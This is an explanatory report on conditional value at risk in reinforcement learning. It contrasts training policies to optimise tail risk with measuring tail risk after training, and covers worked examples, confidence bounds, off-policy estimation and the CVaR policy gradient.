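# Reinforcement learning that optimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), compared with measuring tail risk after training

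## What CVaR measures, and its two uses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst twentieth or the worst tenth. It comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall and describes how badly a portfolio does in its bad cases. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, researchers use CVaR in two ways. Some train a system to maximise it. Others train a system to maximise its average result, then compute CVaR to describe the finished system. The calculation is the same in both cases, but CVaR affects the resulting system only when it is used in training.

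### Policies, returns and the average

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) uses a simple version with finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which in practice is often a neural network. One complete run is a trajectory, or rollout, and the total reward collected along it is the return. Because chance affects where the agent goes at each step, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and the average is only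 one feature of it.

Risk-neutral training maximises the policy's average return, so a point of return lost in a catastrophe counts as much as a point lost anywhere else.

Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, while policy B always returns 6. The mean of A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so risk-neutral training selects A. That is the better choice if the −50 is one lost bet among thousands, because the losses average out. But if the −50 represents a car crash, many people would give up one point of average return to avoid it.

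### From value at risk to CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is an older measure of tail risk than CVaR. It depends on a risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes to consider. The VaR is the α-quantile of the return, which is the smallest value x for which the probability of a return at or below x is at least α. In other words, it is the best result within the worst fraction α of outcomes. For policy A at α = 0.10, the probability of a return of −50 or less is only 0.05, so the VaR is the next possible return, 10. A reader who saw only this value would not know that A had any bad outcomes.

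VaR gives the minimum loss in the worst cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, argue that the natural question is what loss to expect in those cases, which is what CVaR measures. The worst tenth of A's outcomes consists of the 5% of runs that return −50 and another 5% that return 10, so the CVaR is their average, −20. If the loss grew from 50 to 60, the CVaR would fall to −25 but the VaR would not change.

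When outcomes repeat, Acerbi and Tasche calculate CVaR by sorting the outcomes from worst to best and averaging exactly the first fraction α, splitting a group of equal values if necessary. In a hundred typical runs of A, the worst tenth is the five runs at −50 and five of the ninety-five runs at 10. Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR, which works for continuous distributions. But every outcome of A is at or below its VaR of 10, so that definition gives the plain mean, 7.

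For any α of at least 0.05, the CVaR of A is 10 − 3/α. It is −2 at α = 0.25, 4 at α = 0.5, and 7, the mean, at α = 1. For α below 0.05 it stays at −50, the worst outcome. Raising α therefore moves the CVaR continuously from the worst outcome to the mean, whereas the VaR of A jumps from −50 to 10 as α passes 0.05. The CVaR of B is 6 at every α, so the two policies tie at α = 0.75, and B has the higher CVaR at any smaller α.

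Conventions differ between fields, which causes confusion. Reinforcement learning counts returns, so higher is better and the bad tail is at the low end. Finance mostly counts losses. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) uses probability levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 in this report's notation, but it uses the letter α for the loss threshold. Wang and colleagues count returns but write τ for the risk level. A's CVaR of 20 at level 0.90 in the loss convention is equivalent to a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.10 in the return convention.

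### Coherence

According to Acerbi and Tasche, essentially all banks and regulators had adopted VaR as best practice by 2001. The theoretical case against it came from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk ought to have and called a measure with all four "coherent". The paper checked existing methods against these properties, including American securities rules and quantile methods such as VaR. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit it with starting the axiomatic theory of risk measures.

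The properties are easiest to understand if we treat the risk of a position as the capital its owner should hold against it. When CVaR is calculated on returns, this capital is the CVaR with its sign reversed. A position that never loses money should require no capital (monotonicity). Adding a sure gain of one dollar should lower the required capital by one dollar (translation invariance). Doubling a position should double the required capital (positive homogeneity). Two positions together should never require more capital than the sum of what each requires alone (sub-additivity).

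VaR fails the last of these, as three independent copies of policy A show. At α = 0.10 each copy has a VaR of 10, so the separate figures sum to 30. But the chance that at least one copy loses is about 14%, which exceeds 10%, so the VaR of the combined return is 10 + 10 − 50 = −30. The combination looks riskier only because the separate figures exclude each copy's possible loss, which lies beyond the quantile. CVaR correctly rates the combination as less risky, at about −34 compared with −60 for the sum of the separate figures. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank with several branches. Even if each branch holds enough capital by its own VaR, the regulator cannot conclude that the bank as a whole does.

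### Two other forms of the same number

Sorting outcomes and averaging the bottom of the list is a fine way to measure CVaR. It is awkward to optimise, because the list reorders itself whenever the policy changes. The main contribution of Rockafellar and Uryasev was a formula that avoids the sorting. For a return X it reads:

CVaR(X) = max over y of { y − E[(y − X)⁺] / α }

Here E is the average over outcomes, y is a trial threshold, and (y − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of y, or zero if it does not. Raising y by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, and the second term subtracts that amount multiplied by the probability of falling below y and divided by α. The total increases as long as that probability is less than α, so the best y is the α-quantile, which is the VaR. The maximisation therefore finds the VaR as well, so it does not have to be computed first.

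For policy A at α = 0.10, the expression equals y/2 − 25 when y is between −50 and 10, so it rises with y. When y is above 10, every outcome is below y, and the expression becomes 70 − 9y, which falls as y increases. The maximum is therefore −20, at y = 10.

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the result in 1999 for continuous distributions only. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends it to distributions with jumps. The extension matters in practice because any finite sample of runs is a distribution made entirely of jumps, as is Policy A's distribution.

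The formula has two consequences that carry over to reinforcement learning. First, once the threshold y is fixed, the problem involves only an ordinary average of a transformed return, so methods built for averages can work on it. Second, one can search for the decision and the threshold together. For portfolios, this joint search is easy because the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and on sampled data it reduces to linear programming. Convexity does not generally hold for policies in an MDP. Wang and colleagues point out that the threshold search in their sequential algorithm has to maximise a non-concave function, which may have several peaks.

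The third form defines CVaR as the lowest average return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary cannot make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was, so at α = 0.10 the cap is a factor of ten. The adversary raises the probability of −50 from 0.05 to 0.5 and leaves the remaining 0.5 on 10, which gives an average of −25 + 5 = −20. It cannot lower the average for policy B, because every outcome is 6.

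The dual form shows that CVaR can express robustness to errors in estimated probabilities as well as an attitude to risk. If the estimated probability of disaster under A is wrong by a factor of up to ten, the true average could be as low as −20. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for MDPs, in which the CVaR of the return equals the expected return when an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities within a certain set. A policy with a high CVaR is therefore robust, within that set, to errors in the model's probabilities. This robustness doesn't extend to outcomes missing from the model, because the adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes the model already includes.

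### Variance, entropic risk and entropic VaR

Variance is the oldest alternative to CVaR, but it counts unusually high returns as risk. If we reflect policy A's returns around their mean, it returns 4 with probability 0.95 and 64 with probability 0.05. The mean and variance stay at 7 and 171, but the rare event is now a gain, and the CVaR at α = 0.10 rises from −20 to 4. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that when returns are normally distributed and the requirement of a minimum average return is binding, the portfolio with the least variance also has the best VaR and the best CVaR. Choosing CVaR over variance therefore assumes that the tails are lopsided or heavy.

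Entropic risk has no cut-off. It averages the exponential of the loss, which gives worse outcomes more weight, and then takes a logarithm to convert the result back: −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)]. The parameter θ controls how quickly the weight grows. With θ = 0.1, policy A scores about −20.5, close to its CVaR. Doubling all of A's returns lowers the score to about −70, rather than doubling it to about −41. Entropic risk therefore lacks positive homogeneity and is not coherent, and changing the units of reward changes the degree of risk aversion.

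Entropic VaR fixes this. It is coherent, and its adversary has a limit on the total distortion of the distribution instead of a cap on each outcome. The distortion is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Entropic VaR is never more optimistic than CVaR at the same α. For A at α = 0.10, it is about −43.

### Measuring the tail, or training on it

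The two uses of CVaR lead to different systems in the example of A and B. Risk-neutral training selects A. An evaluator who then measures CVaR at α = 0.10 correctly reports −20, which may be alarming, but the system is still A. Training on CVaR selects B because its CVaR is 6 rather than −20, although its average return is one point lower.

An evaluator can switch to B if it exists, and choosing the best of several finished policies by their measured CVaR is already a crude form of optimisation. But nothing in risk-neutral training favours B. Such training produces one policy, or several optimised for the same average, and the evaluator can pick only the least bad of these. Evaluation may still lead people to hold the system back or retrain it, but they make that decision outside the algorithm.

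Training on CVaR creates problems that evaluation does not. One is that the objective ignores returns above the tail. A policy that returns 6 a tenth of the time and 100 otherwise has the same CVaR at α = 0.10 as policy B, so an algorithm that maximises CVaR alone ranks the two equally. Some methods therefore maximise the average return and use CVaR as a constraint. Wang and colleagues trace this approach to work by Chow and Ghavamzadeh in 2014.

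B may also be hard to reach even if it is the better policy. Consider an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy for a given threshold and improving the threshold for a given policy. If it starts from A with the threshold y at 10, the best value for A, the formula gives −20 for A and 10 − 4/0.10 = −30 for B, so the algorithm never leaves A. Moving gradually towards B doesn't help either. A policy that plays B in one run out of fifty and A in the rest has a CVaR of −20.2, slightly worse than A alone, because the occasional 6 displaces a 10 from the tail more often than it displaces a −50. The mixture overtakes A only when the share of B passes about 7%. A CVaR algorithm can therefore miss the best policy under CVaR even without sampling noise, which the usual methods, including the CVaR policy gradient, also have to cope with.

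Here, CVaR applies to the total return, judged once from the start of the run. Nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step to the rest of the run, is a different and generally more conservative objective.

### When a run can only pass or fail

Many tasks have no −50. A program passes its tests or does not; an answer is harmful or it is not. Let the return be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the probability of failure. If p is below α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the failures, which contribute nothing, and a remainder α − p of successes. The average is (α − p)/α, so

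CVaR = 1 − p/α when p < α, and 0 otherwise.

The adversary leads to the same result by multiplying the failure probability by 1/α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.05, a system has a CVaR of 0.8 if it fails in 1% of runs, 0.6 if it fails in 2%, and zero if it fails in 5% or more.

The mean return is 1 − p. Below the cut-off, CVaR and the mean are both straight lines that fall as p rises, so they rank any two policies in the same order and the same policy maximises both. Above the cut-off, CVaR is less informative than the mean because it is zero whether a system fails in 6% of runs or 90%. Training that starts above the cut-off and uses only CVaR therefore gets no signal that failures are becoming less frequent until the rate falls below the cut-off. With pass/fail returns, then, CVaR never ranks one policy above another unless the mean does too. The example of A and B was different because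 returns had a third value. A's ordinary runs earned 10 and B's earned 6, so a higher ordinary return could be traded against the risk of disaster.

The scoring therefore has to be decided before the objective. If some failures are far worse than others, a score that records only "fail" loses that information, and neither CVaR nor the mean can recover it. A graded score records how bad each failure is, so CVaR can measure the severity of the worst ones.

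The pass/fail case also shows how hard it is to learn about the tail. Wang and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on any learner's regret, which is the total CVaR the learner forgoes while finding out which option is best. They compare two options with success probabilities 1 − α and 1 − α + ε. For small ε the options look almost alike in the data, yet their CVaRs differ by ε/α, which at α = 0.05 is twenty times the difference in their means. The bound grows in proportion to 1/√α as α shrinks, so at α = 0.05 it is about four and a half times what it would be without that factor. Telling the two options apart takes the same number of trials whichever objective the learner has, but choosing the wrong one loses more under CVaR.

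## Measuring the tail of a finished policy: reliability metrics for reinforcement learning

Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning systems on the CVaR of the return since at least 2011. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) borrows CVaR from that work but uses it only to describe trained policies and the algorithms that produce them. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, results can change a great deal with the random seed or a detail of the code, and an average score hides this. The paper therefore proposes seven reliability metrics. Three use the inter-quartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which ignores the tails. The other four use CVaR to describe the lower tail.

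### Four distributions to take a tail of

Each of the four metrics applies CVaR to a different distribution. Two of them use the training curve, the scores a policy gets when researchers test it at regular intervals during training. Short-term risk takes the change in score from each test to the next and averages the worst fraction α of those changes. Long-term risk does the same with the drawdown, the gap between the current score and the highest score so far.

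Suppose the scores run 10, 30, 50, 45, 40, 35, 60. Each drop is only 5, so short-term risk looks mild, but the drawdown reaches 15 before the policy recovers. Chan and colleagues divide each change by the time between tests so that more frequent testing does not bias the short-term metric. The drawdown metric has no such correction, and they advise comparing it only between experiments that test equally often.

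To measure risk across runs, the evaluator trains policies many times with one algorithm and averages the worst final scores. To measure risk across rollouts, the evaluator freezes a single trained policy, runs it many times and computes the CVaR of the returns, as in the previous section for policies A and B.

Risk across rollouts is the only one of the four measures that describes a policy someone might deploy, since the other three describe the training algorithm. Those three matter to a team that will have to retrain, or whose system keeps learning while in use, but a dip halfway through training does not harm users of the final version. Risk across runs can also miss disasters, because each run's score is an average (or a median) over the policy's behaviour. If thirty runs each produced a copy of policy A, even the worst run would have an average score of about 7, although every copy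 has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.10.

The length of a rollout also affects the measured tail risk. Chan and colleagues let the evaluator set this length in actions, steps or episodes. A rollout that covers ten episodes averages one bad episode with nine others, which makes the tail look milder.

### The best median did not mean the best reliability

The first experiment compared five algorithms for continuous control (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated bodies that have to walk, swim or reach. The researchers trained each algorithm 30 times per task, for two million steps each time. An automatic tuner chose some of the settings for each task to optimise final performance. The researchers then froze the final policy from each run and recorded 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps each.

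The second experiment used existing training data for four variants of DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, on 60 Atari games with five runs per game. Because games and tasks score on different scales, Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. They computed confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs with replacement to measure how much the ranking varies. To compare two algorithms, they used permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the runs between the two and count how often the shuffled runs produce a gap as large as the observed one.

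The algorithm with the best median performance was not always the most reliable. In the control tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best medians, but both did relatively poorly on every metric that describes the finished policy. SAC beat TD3 on every reliability metric during training. On Atari, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, had a significantly better median than IQN, which learns the distribution of returns. But IQN scored better than Rainbow on many of the reliability metrics, sometimes significantly.

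Chan and colleagues divide the metrics for finished policies by the policy's median performance. A policy with a median of 5,000 and a CVaR of 2,000 would score 0.40, while one with a median of 300 and a CVaR of 200 would score 0.67. The second would rank as more reliable even though its bad runs earn a tenth as much. SAC and TD3 have high medians, which lower their scores. Their low rank means that their bad rollouts fall far below their typical ones, but someone who cares about the worst return in absolute terms might still choose them.

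### A test of reward functions in cyber defence

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the rollout metric to compare reward functions. Its agents defend a simulated computer network against an attacker that spreads from machine to machine. Designers of such simulators usually write dense rewards, which penalise many states and actions at every step. The alternative is a sparse reward, such as +1 for each step on which no machine is compromised and 0 otherwise.

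To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues count the largest number of compromised machines at any point in a step, including those that the defender repairs before the step ends. Lower counts are better, so the worst 5% of results are the highest counts. They trained 25 agents for each configuration and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They used two simulators, Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines in a line, and MiniCAGE, with 13 hosts in three connected subnetworks. The table gives the results for agents trained with PPO and, for Yawning Titan, with the larger of two sets of actions.

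| Reward function | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| Complex dense (the simulator's default in MiniCAGE) | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

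Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective agents and lower-risk policies, provided that the reward matches the goal and the agent encounters it often enough to learn. The sparse negative reward fails the second condition because the defender receives the penalty less often as it improves. The Yawning Titan results support the conclusion, but the tail measure there adds little information beyond the mean, since both rank the five rewards in the same order.

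In MiniCAGE, the ranking of the top three rewards changes completely between the mean and the tail. The sparse positive reward has the best mean and the default dense reward the third best, but the default has much the best tail. Its advantage in the tail is 1.09 machines, while its disadvantage in the mean is only 0.12. The same reversal appeared when the researchers trained the agents with DQN, so it is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm. The claim of lower risk therefore does not hold against the default reward in MiniCAGE.

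An appendix to the paper traces the bad tail to attacks that reach the operational server, the attacker's final target. These attacks succeeded 0.28 times per episode against agents trained with the sparse positive reward and 0.03 times against agents trained with the default reward, which includes a penalty of 10 for a successful attack. Bates and colleagues suggest that better tuning might fix the problem, or that the default agents protect the server by sacrificing other important machines, which they think no real defender could accept.

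It is also somewhat unclear which tail the figures describe. The paper defines the metric over rollouts of a fixed policy, but the appendix refers to the worst 5% of policies, which would make the metric closer to a measure of risk across training runs. No agent was trained on the metric in either case, and Bates and colleagues leave the use of CVaR as a training constraint in cyber defence to future work.

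### How far to trust a tail estimate

An estimate of CVaR from n rollouts depends mainly on the worst αn of them. At α = 0.05, that means the worst 50 of 1,000 rollouts. Chan and colleagues recorded 30 rollouts for each control policy, so an estimate at the same α would depend mainly on the worst one or two.

With 1,000 rollouts of policy A, the standard error of its mean is about 0.4. The standard error of its CVaR at α = 0.10 is about 4.1, ten times as large, because the formula divides the sampling error in the failure rate by α.

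Rare failures are a worse problem because an evaluation can miss them entirely. A failure with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in 1,000 independent rollouts, and an evaluator needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Suppose a policy normally returns 10 but loses 10,000 in one run out of a thousand. Its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −190, but the estimate is exactly 10 in 37% of evaluations with 1,000 rollouts. Bootstrapping does not help, because resampling data that contain no failure never produces one. Plain sampling is impractical for much rarer events, so researchers who study rare harmful outputs of language models use other estimators.

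Confidence bounds give a more honest picture. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) states one that Brown proved in 2007. Written for returns, with Ĉ for the estimate from n rollouts, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

CVaR ≥ Ĉ − (b − a) √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) ).

The bound holds if the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution and every possible return lies between known limits a and b. For 1,000 rollouts, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the term after the minus sign is 64% of the range from a to b. Reducing it to 10% takes about 41,000 rollouts.

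The lower limit a has to come from knowledge of the task. An evaluator who reads it off the data will set it too high whenever the data contain no disaster. For the policy that can lose 10,000, a sample of 1,000 rollouts with no failures and the correct limits give a lower bound of about −6,400, which is valid but very loose. If the evaluator also knows that the policy can only earn 10 or lose 10,000, the same sample implies that the failure probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the CVaR is at least −590.

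*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the range under the square root with the CVaR of the loss, which tightens the bound when even the bad losses are small. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers returns with no known limits, but one of its results requires tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. This is again an assumption about outcomes the evaluator may never have seen.

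*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) explains a third approach, which Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019. The evaluator draws a band around the sampled distribution, wide enough to contain the true one with high probability, and computes the CVaR of the worst distribution inside the band. With 1,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, the band allows 3.9 percentage points of probability to move to the lowest possible return. At α = 0.05, that return therefore accounts for 3.9 of the worst 5 percentage points, whatever the rollouts contained. The 2025 paper extends the method to samples from a different distribution, provided the evaluator can bound the difference between that distribution and the true one. Someone who tests in a simulator and deploys in the real world needs such a bound, which is usually the hardest part to justify.

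### Estimating a policy's tail from another policy's data

Sometimes an evaluator cannot run the new policy because a trial would be unethical or too expensive. A hospital considering a new treatment rule, for example, has records only of patients treated under the old one. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2021) estimates the new policy's tail from such records. A contextual bandit is a single-step decision problem in which the policy sees a case, chooses an action and receives a reward.

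The method is a form of importance sampling. Each record gets a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy took it. If the old policy chose a treatment in 10% of cases and the new one would choose it in 50%, each record of that treatment counts five times. For any reward level t, the weighted share of records with rewards at or below t estimates the new policy's chance of a reward that low. Doing this for every t gives an estimate of the whole reward distribution, from which the evaluator can calculate the CVaR, mean and variance.

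If rewards lie between 0 and D and the estimated distribution is off by at most ε at every point, the CVaR is off by at most Dε/α. Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on ε for a given number of records. Suppose there are two treatments, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the old policy and 0.5 each under the new one. With 100,000 records, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, their bound on the CVaR error is about 64% of the reward range. Brown's bound is just as wide with 1,000 direct rollouts. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error may be much smaller.

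The method requires that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take. This requirement is harder to meet when estimating a tail than a mean. A cautious old policy rarely reaches situations where a bolder one would fail, so even a large set of its records can contain almost nothing about the new policy's worst cases.

The weights are far more unequal in longer problems, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the new policy is deterministic and the old one chooses the same action 90% of the time at each of 200 steps, fewer than one in a billion of the old policy's trajectories match the new policy throughout, and the rest get a weight of zero. Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the problem with a doubly robust estimator. They build a model of the environment from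 the data, use it to predict the distribution of returns, and apply the weights only to correct the model's errors. When the model is good, the corrections are small and extreme weights distort the estimate less, but noise from chance events in the environment remains.

The tests used trajectories of 200 steps in two simulators, a grid world with a costly cliff and a model of diabetes treatment. The estimator beat importance sampling in every case tested, although the model alone sometimes did better when data were very scarce. In the earlier bandit experiments, the estimator needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling on one dataset. On another, where the model was poor at first, it did worse than importance sampling until more data arrived. The CVaR plots in the two papers use levels of 0.5 and 0.25, which are much milder tails than α = 0.05, where performance would depend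 on far fewer records.

### Choosing a policy by its measured CVaR

Selecting among finished policies by their measured CVaR is a middle option between measuring the tail and training on it. It can help a lot when training runs differ widely. In one of the 50-machine networks that Bates and colleagues tested, the 25 agents trained with the sparse positive and negative reward averaged 18.04 compromised machines, while the best of them averaged 0.94. That comparison uses mean scores, but a team could rank the same agents by CVaR.

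The winner's measured score is too high on average, because a policy can win through a lucky measurement as well as through good performance. Suppose all 25 candidates are copies of policy A, each measured on 1,000 rollouts. Every copy has a true CVaR of −20 at α = 0.10, measured with a standard error of about 4.1. The best of 25 measurements is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so the team would report roughly −12 for a policy whose CVaR is −20. If the team had selected by the mean, the same effect would have added only 0.8 to the reported score. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 3.2 standard errors for a thousand.

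Selection is even more misleading when failures are rare. If 25 candidates each lose 10,000 in one run out of a thousand on average, about nine will complete 1,000 rollouts without a failure. The team will almost certainly choose one of these and report a CVaR of 10 instead of the true −190.

Measuring the selected policy again on fresh rollouts removes the selection bias, but a smaller bias remains. The usual CVaR estimate uses the threshold that maximises the formula on the sample, so it is slightly optimistic on average even for a single policy. If fresh rollouts are impractical, the team can use a bound that holds for all candidates at once. For Brown's bound, this means dividing δ by 25, which widens the margin by about a third.

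Fresh rollouts correct the reported score but do not improve the choice of policy. To improve the choice, a team can train more candidates, varying the settings or the reward function as well as the random seed. In MiniCAGE, a team would pick the sparse positive reward if it compared means and the default reward if it compared tails. Chan and colleagues used an automatic tuner to search for settings with high final performance. If the tuner targeted CVaR across rollouts instead, the search would optimise the tail, although each training run within it would still maximise the average.

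## Training on the worst trajectories: the CVaR policy gradient

A team that wants better tail outcomes than its finished policies offer has to optimise for the tail during training. The most direct way is to alter the policy gradient, a training method that samples trajectories and makes the actions in each one more or less likely according to the trajectory's score. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) worked out how to do this for CVaR in *Policy Gradients Beyond Expectations*. Luo and Delage (2026) still call the resulting method common and practical in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

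### The ordinary policy gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each action under the policy and each transition in the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action terms depend on θ. The gradient of the trajectory's log-probability with respect to θ, known as the score, is therefore the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. The learner can compute it without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

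The gradient of the average return is the average of return times score. With N sampled trajectories, the learner estimates this gradient by weighting each trajectory's score by R/N, where R is the trajectory's return, and summing. Moving θ in that direction makes high-return trajectories more likely.

Probabilities sum to one, so the score averages zero over all trajectories. Subtracting the same constant from every return therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Practitioners often subtract the average return to reduce noise. The update then makes trajectories with above-average returns more likely and those with below-average returns less likely.

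### Why the threshold's movement drops out

For a policy with parameters θ, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev reads

CVaR(θ) = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)⁺] / α }.

With y fixed, the only part of the objective that depends on θ is an ordinary average, so the ordinary policy gradient applies. A trajectory with a return above y has no shortfall, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, while one at or below y contributes its score with a weight proportional to (R − y)/α.

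However, the best y is the α-quantile q, which moves when the policy changes. One might expect the gradient to need an extra term for this movement. By the chain rule, that term would be the rate at which q moves, multiplied by the slope of the expression in braces with respect to y. That slope is zero at y = q, because q is where the expression reaches its maximum. The extra term vanishes, which leaves

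gradient of CVaR = E[ (R − q) × score | R ≤ q ].

Tamar and colleagues reached the same result by differentiating the integral over the tail directly. This produces a boundary term because the edge of the tail moves. The tail must always contain probability α, and differentiating that condition gives a second equation with the same boundary term. Combining the two equations cancels the boundary term and leaves the −q in the formula.

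To use the formula, the learner samples N trajectories and takes the αN-th lowest return (rounding αN up) as its estimate of q. Each trajectory with return R at or below q gets the weight (R − q)/(αN), and the rest get zero.

### A batch of ten

Suppose ten trajectories return 12, 11, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −20, and α = 0.2. The mean is 5.3. The worst fifth consists of 2 and −20, so the CVaR is −9 and q is 2. The table gives the weight of each trajectory's score in the risk-neutral and CVaR updates. The risk-neutral update subtracts the mean from each return.

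| Return | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral weight | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.33 | −2.53 |
| CVaR weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −11 |

Only the −20 trajectory contributes to the CVaR update. The trajectory that returned 2 is also in the tail, but its return equals the threshold, so its weight is zero. The risk-neutral update also gives the −20 trajectory the most weight, 44% of the total in absolute terms, but it uses all ten trajectories. If the best return were 1,000 instead of 12, the mean would rise to 104.1 and the risk-neutral update would push down the probability of the other nine trajectories, while the CVaR update would not change.

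CVaR weights are never positive. The update makes the actions in the −20 run less likely, and other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. The update doesn't directly reinforce good runs, so the learner may never learn which actions made them succeed, a failure known as blindness to success.

The trajectory at the threshold always has a weight of zero, so a batch gives no update unless αN exceeds 1. With α = 0.1, the batch above would have q = −20 and every weight would be zero. The weights are also all zero if the returns in the tail are equal, as in a pass/fail task with a failure rate above α. Luo and Delage say that researchers often overlook this problem because they assume continuous rewards.

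### The threshold cannot be left out

The CVaR update must subtract q, although the risk-neutral update does not have to subtract the mean, because the score averages to zero over all trajectories but not over the tail alone. Without the subtraction, the two tail trajectories in the batch would have weights of 2/2 = 1 and −20/2 = −10, so the update would make the second-worst of the ten trajectories more likely.

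Tamar and colleagues show how large this error can get. Let the return follow a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and let α = 0.5. Raising θ by one raises every return by one, so the true gradient of the CVaR is exactly 1. Without the threshold, the estimate averages 1 − 0.80θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25. Most returns are then positive, and the naive update reinforces bad runs that have positive returns. (The paper's appendix has the sign of θ reversed in this estimate.)

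### Bias and convergence

The sample quantile is a biased estimate of the true quantile, so the gradient estimate is biased too. Tamar and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient converges to the true one as the number of trajectories, N, grows. Under a further condition on the distribution of returns, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so using four times as many trajectories halves the bound on the bias.

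Their convergence theorem assumes that returns are continuous, that VaR and CVaR change smoothly with θ, and that the score is bounded, as it is for the commonly used softmax policies. The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The batch size must grow without limit, because a fixed batch would leave a permanent bias, but it can grow slowly. With a step size of 1/i at iteration i, a batch of (log i)⁴ trajectories is enough, which is about 2,300 at iteration 1,000 and 36,000 at one million.

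Even then, the theorem guarantees only a local optimum. Policy A from the first section can be a local optimum, because mixing in a little of the safer policy B lowers the CVaR.

### The Tetris experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, using the standard 10-by-20 board and seven shapes. They changed the scoring so that clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, and they stopped each game after 1,000 steps. Clearing four lines together therefore earned four times as much as clearing them one at a time, but to do it a player has to let the stack build up and wait for the right piece.

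The policy was a softmax over standard Tetris features. The researchers first trained it for several iterations with the ordinary policy gradient. From that point, they trained one copy with the ordinary gradient and another with the CVaR gradient until each had roughly converged. They used α = 0.05 and batches of 1,000 games, so each CVaR update used the worst 50 games.

The CVaR policy ended with a lower average score but a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The paper plots both results but doesn't give the values. A histogram of 10,000 games with each final policy shows fewer very low scores under the CVaR policy. The learned parameters differed most for wells, which are columns of empty cells with filled cells on both sides. Filling a deep well can clear several lines at once, but building one raises the stack and risks ending the game. The CVaR policy avoided deep wells more strongly.

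This is good evidence that the gradient can produce a safer way of playing and not just a worse one, because the change in behaviour matches the source of the risk. It is weaker evidence about how often a safer way exists, since the researchers chose the scoring and time limit to sharpen the conflict between average and tail performance. The shared starting point also meant that the CVaR learner didn't have to learn the basics of the game from its worst attempts. The experiment fell outside the theorem, which requires growing batches and continuous returns, because the batches were fixed in size and Tetris scores are whole numbers.

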